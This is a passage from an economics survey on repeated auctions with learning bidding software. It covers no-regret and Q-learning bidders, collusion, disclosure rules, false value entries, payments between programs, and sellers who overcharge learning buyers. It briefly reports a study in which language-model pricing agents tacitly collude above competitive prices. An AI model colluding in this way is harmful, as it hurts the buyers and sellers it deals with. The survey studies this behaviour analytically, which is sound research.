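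Other software leads to other results, and even to a different ranking of the two formats.

| Software | Values | What it learns after a round | First-price result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Equal and constant | Its own profit | Average bid 0.24 with a value of 1 |
| Q-learning | Equal and constant | What every bid would have earned | Highly competitive bids |
| Multiplicative weights | Constant | What every bid would have earned | Price close to v2 |
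| EXP3-IX | New random value each round | Its own profit | Revenue 0.347 (equilibrium 0.333) |
| Multiplicative weights | New random value each round | What every bid would have earned | Revenue 0.320 (equilibrium 0.333) |

The third row comes from simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan. Their bidders also reached the second-highest value when their values were equal, though very slowly. In the second-price auction, the same software earned the seller only about half of v2, so the two auctions rank in the opposite order from their ranking with Q-learning.

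The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues, who simulated two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. EXP3-IX, a low-regret method that needs to observe only its own profits, took a million rounds to get this close to the equilibrium revenue, compared with 400,000 for multiplicative weights. With ten bidders, the seller's revenue was 0.78 under EXP3-IX, compared with 0.82 in equilibrium.

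EXP3-IX does well with the same limited feedback, so the feedback alone cannot explain Q-learning's low bids. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* argues that the low bids depend on particular implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same algorithm. The Q-learning simulations also have only two bidders with identical, fixed values, while a real exchange has many bidders whose values change with every visitor. They still show that the auction format a seller should prefer may depend on bidding software she did not choose.

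### Language models as bidders

Large language models can also bid, and they need no training on the specific auction. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) has two of them bid in the setting of Banchio and Skrzypacz, with equal values of 1, 3.2 or 10. After each round the models learn whether they won and the lowest bid that would have won, the same feedback that made Q-learning bidders competitive. The paper mainly studies sellers who set prices. It finds that they charge more than the competitive level and reports that this finding extends to auctions. Better feedback may therefore not make every kind of bidding software competitive.

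Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compare human subjects with language models, mainly GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all came out in 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Like people, the models deviated more from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and ascending prices generally helped them. But their mistakes often went in a different direction. In second-price auctions, people bid too much, while most of the models that deviated bid too little.

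That difference matters to the seller in a second-price auction, because revenue exceeds v2 if human runners-up bid above their values but falls short of it if software runners-up bid below theirs. Experiments with people can therefore wrongly predict whether revenue from software bidders will be above or below v2, even where they rank the auction formats correctly.

The wording of the rules can matter too. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), three language models bid for an item, each with a random value between 0 and 49. The paper tests a sealed second-price auction and one in which the price rises until a single bidder remains. It also varies the instructions, for instance by describing the second-price payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Its subtitle states the conclusion that simple interfaces steer such bidders. An adjustment rule that fits a model's bidding under one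 set of instructions may therefore not fit it under another, even in the same auction.

### How the two assumptions compare

A bidder can achieve low regret on her own by choosing suitable software. The rule that losers move first requires less information, but it depends on how quickly bidders react relative to one another. A winner cannot choose to follow it, because she does not know whether a losing bidder is about to raise a bid. She can only delay lowering her own bid and hope that the losers raise theirs sooner.

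| | Losers raise first | Low regret |
|---|---|---|
| What a bidder has to observe | Whether she won | Her profits over many rounds, and ideally the minimum winning price |
| What she has to do | Raise her bid while dissatisfied, and cut it only when nobody else is | Earn nearly as much as her best fixed bid, by any route |
| What a researcher needs | The times of all bid changes and who won | The bids, what other bids would have earned, and the bidder's value or an estimate |
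| Main difficulty in the evidence | Nobody in the field studies above measures the order of moves | Many bidders have substantial regret, some from bidding too much |

A researcher can detect violations of either assumption without knowing the bidders' values. Suppose a winner cuts her bid from 7 to 6 on Monday while a rival is losing with a bid of 5. If the rival raises his bid to 6 on Tuesday and his value has not changed, he could have raised it on Monday, so the winner moved out of turn. A bidder violates the regret assumption if her bids leave her with a large shortfall whatever her value is, as in the example of the advertiser who always bids 5.

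Confirming either assumption is harder. If the rival stays at 5, she may have reached her value or may be slow to react. A bidder whose regret is small at the most favourable value may have a larger regret at the true value. A test of regret also needs a record long enough for the bidder to have learned, whereas one badly timed cut is enough to show that the order of moves does not always hold.

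## When bidders or sellers exploit the learning

The revenue guarantees assume that bidders react to past rounds and that the seller keeps the auction rules fixed. But a bidder may bid low now to keep later prices low, an owner may mislead her own bidding software, and a seller may change the rules to profit from the way software learns. Depending on who exploits the learning, the seller may earn almost nothing or nearly the whole value of the item.

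### Taking turns to keep the price low

Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Beth values it at 7 in every round of a first-price auction. Bids are whole numbers, the lowest permitted bid is 1, and ties go to Ann. In a single auction, both bidding 7 is an equilibrium, and Ann wins and earns 3.

If the auction repeats, they can take turns instead. On Ann's turn she bids 1 and Beth stays out, and on Beth's turn they swap roles. If either breaks the pattern, both bid 7 from then on. While the pattern holds, Ann earns 9 every other round, an average of 4.5 instead of 3, and Beth averages 3 instead of nothing. The seller collects 1 per round instead of 7.

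Ann is most tempted to cheat on Beth's turn, when a bid of 1 would win her the tie and earn her 9 immediately. After that she would earn only 3 per round. If she values profit in the next round at δ times the same profit now, sticking to the pattern is worth 9δ/(1 − δ²) to her and cheating is worth 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

| δ | Ann keeps to the pattern | Ann cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.9 | 42.6 | 36.0 |

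The pattern holds if δ is above about 0.82. Beth has less reason to cheat, because she earns nothing once the price returns to 7. In an auction that runs every minute, δ is close to 1 for almost any bidder.

Economists call this arrangement bid rotation. *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) analyses such schemes, in which the threat of a return to competition deters bidders from breaking the arrangement. These threats are possible only in repeated auctions, where each bid can depend on everything that has happened before. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold her down to. A price of 7 in every round is still an equilibrium, but so are a price of 1 and many patterns in between.

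Turn-taking violates both conditions behind the revenue guarantees. The bidder who waits does not raise her bid even though she is losing. She also has high regret. Against Beth's actual bids, Ann would have earned 9 per round by always bidding 1, which is 4.5 more than she got.

That calculation leaves out Beth's retaliation. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes ordinary regret from policy regret, which compares a player's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the other side had reacted to it. If Ann always bid 1, Beth would soon bid 7 and Ann would win nothing. Ann's best fixed bid would be 7, which earns 3, so she has no policy regret. A bidder with high ordinary regret may therefore be bidding well.

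### Collusion without talking

Turn-taking wastes some of the item's value, because Beth gets the item half the time. If each bidder's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 every round, the item is worth 0.5 on average to the bidder whose turn it is, but 0.67 to whichever bidder values it more. The bidders would like the item to go to whoever values it more each round, but each has a reason to exaggerate their value.

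*Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz, 2001) describes two known solutions to this problem. Bidders who can pay each other can keep the entire surplus. Patient bidders who talk before each auction can do almost as well without money by rewarding one another with better treatment in later rounds. Aoyagi proves a folk theorem for the second case, giving conditions under which bidders do nearly as well as if the one with the highest value always bought at the reserve price.

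Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz find that bidders who never communicate can still do better than simple bid rotation but cannot keep the full surplus. This shortfall shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and a large cartel can come close to full efficiency even if its members observe very little. More bidders raise the revenue guarantee when everyone has low regret, but a large group of patient bidders may also collude more efficiently, so a seller cannot rely on the number of bidders alone.

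Limiting what bidders observe still has some effect on collusion. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* studies bidders who see only who won, not the bids, and who cannot tell one another apart until somebody wins. They cannot collude if their strategies never refer to particular bidders. If their strategies can refer to past winners, sufficiently patient bidders can collude despite these limits.

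The folk theorem shows which outcomes patient bidders could sustain, but people may not find them. In Agranov and Yariv's laboratory experiments (*Collusion through Communication in Auctions*), repeating the auction generally led to less collusion than letting bidders communicate.

### How disclosing bids can lower revenue

Bidders can keep prices low without rotation or threats if a high bid would reveal too much about the bidder's value. *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010) studies repeated first-price auctions in which each bidder's value is either high or low and never changes. It excludes rotation by considering only strategies that depend on bidders' beliefs about one another's values.

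Suppose three very patient bidders each have a value of 10 or 4 with equal probability, and the seller publishes all the bids. If everyone bids 4, each wins a third of the time, so a bidder with value 10 earns 6/3 = 2 per round. If she bids slightly more, she wins, but the others learn that her value is high. She can then keep buying at about 4 only if both rivals have low values, which has probability 1/4. Otherwise a high-value rival competes with her and the price rises to 10. Revealing her value therefore earns her about 6/4 = 1.5 per round, so she prefers to keep bidding 4.

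The seller collects 4 per round, although the second-highest value averages 7. With N patient bidders, each with probability q of a high value, everyone bidding the low value is an equilibrium if

(1 − q)^(N − 1) ≤ 1/N.

The minimum q is 50% with two bidders but only about 23% with ten. More rivals make it easier to sustain the low price, because a bidder who reveals a high value is more likely to face another high-value bidder.

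| What bidders learn after each round | Can everyone bid 4? | Can bidders with value 10 always bid more? |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether they won | No | Yes, with revenue near 7 |
| The winning bid | Yes, with revenue of 4 | Yes, with revenue near 7 |
| All the bids | Yes, with revenue of 4 | No |

If bidders learn only whether they won, a bidder with value 10 can bid slightly above 4 and win without revealing why, so the low price does not last. The published version, *Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2018), reaches the same conclusion about the three disclosure rules.

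In the equilibrium constructed for this case, the winner gradually cuts her bid to find the lowest one that still wins, while losers with high values keep their bids constant and wait for hers to fall. This is nearly the reverse of the rule that losers raise their bids before winners cut theirs. Revenue holds up because a patient winner cuts slowly. If she loses, she and her rival both know that they have high values, and the price rises to 10 permanently.

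The case for secrecy depends on bidders reasoning this far ahead. Disclosure may work better when bidders use software that learns by trial and error, as in the Q-learning simulations, where telling bidders the lowest winning bid made them more competitive. Bergemann and Hörner's results also assume that each bidder has one of two possible values, which never changes. When values are drawn independently each round, a high bid today reveals nothing about the bidder's value tomorrow.

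A similar effect appears when bidders are unsure of a common value. *Private Information in Sequential Common-Value Auctions* (Hörner and Jamison, 2006) studies two bidders who buy identical items one after another and see each other's bids. If only one has private information and both are patient, that information comes out fairly quickly and the seller earns nearly the full value. If both have private information, each hides good news by bidding low, and on average they bid no more than the lowest estimate of the item's value that either could have.

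### Owners who mislead their own software

A bidder who uses software can also influence prices through the value she enters. Suppose Beth values an item at 0.4, Ann values it at 0.5, and both use multiplicative weights in a second-price auction. If Beth enters 0.4, her software almost always loses. Kolumbus and Nisan show that she earns more by entering 1. The bidding then goes as in the earlier example with values of 1 and 0.5, so Beth wins almost every round at an average price of about 0.27 and earns about 0.13 per round.

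Ann could respond by entering a false value too. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the owners. In each, one owner enters the highest value she can and wins, and the other enters any value below a limit that is less than twice the winner's true value. The loser earns nothing whatever she enters below that limit, so she has no reason to prefer one such value to another. Revenue may be close to zero or close to the winner's true value, and the winner may be the bidder who values the item less.

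In a first-price auction, if the bids of mean-based software with low regret settle, the winner pays about the second-highest value entered. The owners then in effect face a second-price auction and have no reason to enter false values. If Beth entered 1 in this first-price auction, her software would win at about 0.5, and she would lose 0.1 per round.

The first-price rule does not protect the seller when there is more than one item. In Kolumbus and Nisan's GFP auction, two bidders who value a click at 1 compete for slots with 1 and 0.5 clicks. If both enter their true values, the seller gets 31% of the slots' total value of 1.5, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium. If they choose their entries strategically, one enters a very high value, the other enters about 0.54, and the seller's share falls to 11%, or about 0.17 per round.

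The low entry brings the price down. The software with the high value needs to bid only enough to discourage its rival from taking the top slot, and a rival whose entered value is 0.54 per click will pay little for the extra half click. The rival's owner accepts the bottom slot and pays very little for it.

### Payments between programs

Owners could also have their software pay other bidders' software during the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each owner chooses in advance how much her program will pay each of the others in each round, depending on everyone's bids in that round. The programs then learn to bid as usual, counting the payments as part of their profits.

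Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Beth values it at 7 in a second-price auction, and Ann's program has learned to bid above 7. If Ann's program offers Beth's program 1 whenever it bids 0, Beth's program earns 1 by bidding 0 and nothing by any other losing bid. If it won, it would have to pay more than the 7 the item is worth to Beth. It therefore learns to bid 0, and Ann pays 1 per round to Beth instead of 7 to the seller, who gets nothing.

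Kolumbus and colleagues prove that some owner has a reason to offer payments in second-price auctions, and also in first-price auctions if the bidders use mean-based software. In second-price auctions with any number of bidders whose values all differ, there are equilibria in which the bidders keep almost the whole value and revenue tends to zero. In first-price auctions with two bidders, revenue is low but stays above zero.

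Cartels have long used side payments, but here the programs can make them automatically after every round, without their owners having to meet or trust one another. The result still assumes that owners know enough about one another to choose good payment rules, that they leave those rules in place while the programs learn, and that the programs can transfer money. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how owners would arrive at these equilibria.

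### How a seller can overcharge a learning buyer

Mean-based bidding software keeps using a bid that has done well in the past, so a seller who knows this can make a bid profitable for a while and then charge more for it.

Braverman and colleagues give an example with one buyer, whose value is drawn anew each round. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 1/2. Against a buyer who understands the auction, the seller's best fixed price earns 1/4 per round, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this. This is Myerson's optimal revenue, the most that any truthful auction can earn.

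Suppose there are 1,200 rounds and the buyer can bid only 0 or 1. A bid of 0 never wins, and a bid of 1 always does. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the rest. The software treats each value separately and makes whichever bid would have earned more so far at that value.

| Rounds | Price | Value 1/4 | Value 1/2 | Value 1 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 0 | Bids 1; total rises to 150 | Bids 1; total rises to 300 | Bids 1; total rises to 600 | 0 |
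| 601–800 | 1 | Bids 1; total falls to 0 | Bids 1; total falls to 200 | Bids 1; total stays at 600 | 200 |
| 801–1,200 | 1 | Bids 0 | Bids 1; total falls to 0 | Bids 1; total stays at 600 | 200 |

The totals are what a bid of 1 would have earned so far if the buyer had held that value in every round. The seller collects 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

The software has no regret at either of the lower values, because bidding 0 throughout would also have earned nothing. It pays 1 for items worth 1/4 or 1/2 because the free rounds still give that bid the best record. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer cannot easily tell whether the high price is permanent or a temporary anomaly.

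With more possible bids, the seller can stagger the free and expensive periods so that the buyer wins every round, whatever her value, and ends with almost no profit. The seller then earns nearly 600, the whole value of the items. The same schedule works for any distribution of values. But the seller takes a risk by giving the item away first, because a buyer who turned off her software after round 600 would keep all the profit from the free rounds.

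### Why overbidding matters

The scheme works only if a buyer with a value of 1/4 considers bidding 1. In standard first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value is a dominated strategy, so the owner of a bidding algorithm can safely forbid it. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still earn more than she would from the best fixed price when buyers never overbid, but usually not the full value. Her best method is a pay-your-bid auction with a reserve price that falls over time.

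In the same example, let the reserve be 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and 1/4 for the other 800. At a value of 1/4, the software buys only in the later rounds and pays 1/4. At a value of 1/2, it buys at 1/2, then switches to 1/4 as soon as that bid starts to win. At a value of 1, it bids 1/2 throughout. Bidding 1/2 earns 1/2 in each of 1,200 rounds, while bidding 1/4 earns 3/4 in each of 800, so the lower bid's total matches the higher bid's only in the last round. The seller collects 100 + 100 + 150 = 350.

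The software pays more for the same number of items when the buyer's value is 1 than when it is 1/2, because it only compares fixed bids. A buyer who understood the auction would never do this.

### Overcharging several buyers at once

With several buyers, the seller can collect the full value only if the buyer who values the item most wins it, so the bids have to reveal who that is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) solves this by dividing the auction into phases. In the first half of each phase, the seller runs an ordinary second-price auction. In the second half, she adds a large surcharge for the winner.

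If Ann values the item at 10 and Beth values it at 7, Ann might pay 7 per round in the first half of a phase and 13 in the second. She then pays her full value of 10 on average, but the total gain from her bid stays positive until the phase ends. For the next phase, the seller gets the software to switch to a new bid for each value, having prepared it for these switches in a short set-up period at the start of the auction. Cai and colleagues prove that revenue can come arbitrarily close to the average highest value when buyers' values come from the same distribution and their software is mean-based.

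They describe the auction as fairly impractical, and like the single-buyer auction, it relies on buyers overbidding. The result is more useful as a warning to buyers than as a plan for sellers. With several buyers who never overbid, an auction with a falling reserve is not always best, and the highest revenue the seller can get is still unknown.

### Software that holds the seller to Myerson's revenue

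Buyers can protect themselves by changing what their software learns from. In the example with 1,200 rounds, the software stops buying at a value of 1/4 after round 800 but continues at a value of 1/2 and loses its remaining profit. If it had stopped at both values, the seller would have collected 200 + 100 = 300, which is what the best fixed price earns.

Braverman and colleagues give an algorithm that, at each value, has low regret both about fixed bids and about copying what it did at any lower value. If every buyer uses it, no seller can earn more than Myerson's optimal revenue on average, however she changes the auction. This limit holds because a truthful auction must also satisfy the condition that no buyer gains by acting as if her value were lower. Low regret about fixed bids alone does not ensure this condition.

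Later algorithms get the same protection more simply by learning one bidding rule for all values. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2024 that a version of online gradient ascent gives this protection in first-price auctions with changing reserve prices. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any low-regret algorithm works, including multiplicative weights. The seller may change the auction format every round, as long as higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

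Zhao describes a bidding rule by the share of values at which the buyer makes each bid. When a single buyer only chooses whether to buy at the seller's current price r, the rule is one number p, and she buys when her value is among the top share p. Let w be the lowest value at which she buys. Raising p slightly would earn her about w − r on each extra purchase, so the algorithm uses w − r as its score for raising p.

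The seller's average revenue in the round is pr, which can be written as

pr = pw − p(w − r).

The term pw is what a fixed price of w would earn, so it is at most Myerson's revenue. The algorithm's score for the round is p(w − r). Never buying would have scored zero, and the algorithm has low regret, so its total score cannot fall far below zero. Over all rounds, the seller therefore earns at most Myerson's revenue plus the buyer's regret. For several bidders, the proof replaces the fixed price with a truthful auction constructed for each round.

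The excess over Myerson's revenue grows roughly like √T over T rounds, compared with T^(3/4) for the algorithm of Braverman and colleagues. Over a million rounds, those are about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The buyer needs to know how her own values are distributed, and the limit on the seller's revenue applies when all bidders use software of this kind. This limit protects buyers but does not raise the minimum revenue the seller is guaranteed.

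### One auction for several kinds of buyer

A seller seldom knows whether a buyer looks ahead, learns or considers only the current round, and the best way to sell to one may fail with another. For example, the seller could ask a buyer to pay now for the next round's item, at a price equal to its average value. A buyer who plans one round ahead and trusts the seller has no reason to refuse. In the example with values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the seller would earn 1/2 per round instead of 1/4. But a buyer who considers only the current round's profit would refuse and pay nothing.

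Agrawal and colleagues design a single mechanism that earns some revenue from all of these buyers. The seller chooses a number ε between 0 and 1, and the mechanism guarantees the following shares in the long run.

| Buyer | Guaranteed average revenue | With ε = 0.1 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current round | ε/2 of Myerson's revenue | 0.013 |
| Looks at least one round ahead | 1 − ε of the average value | 0.45 |
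| Has low ordinary regret | ε/(1 + ε) of Myerson's revenue | 0.023 |
| Has low policy regret | 1 − ε of the average value | 0.45 |

Some trade-off of this kind is provably unavoidable. For some distributions, a mechanism that secures 10% of Myerson's revenue from short-sighted buyers cannot secure more than 95% of the average value from buyers who look ahead.

This robustness has serious drawbacks. A fixed price earns 0.25 from every buyer in the example. If some buyers look ahead and the rest consider only the current round, the mechanism's guarantee beats the fixed price only when more than about 54% of them look ahead. The mechanism also requires buyers to accept that they may lose money in some rounds, since it guarantees them a profit only on average.
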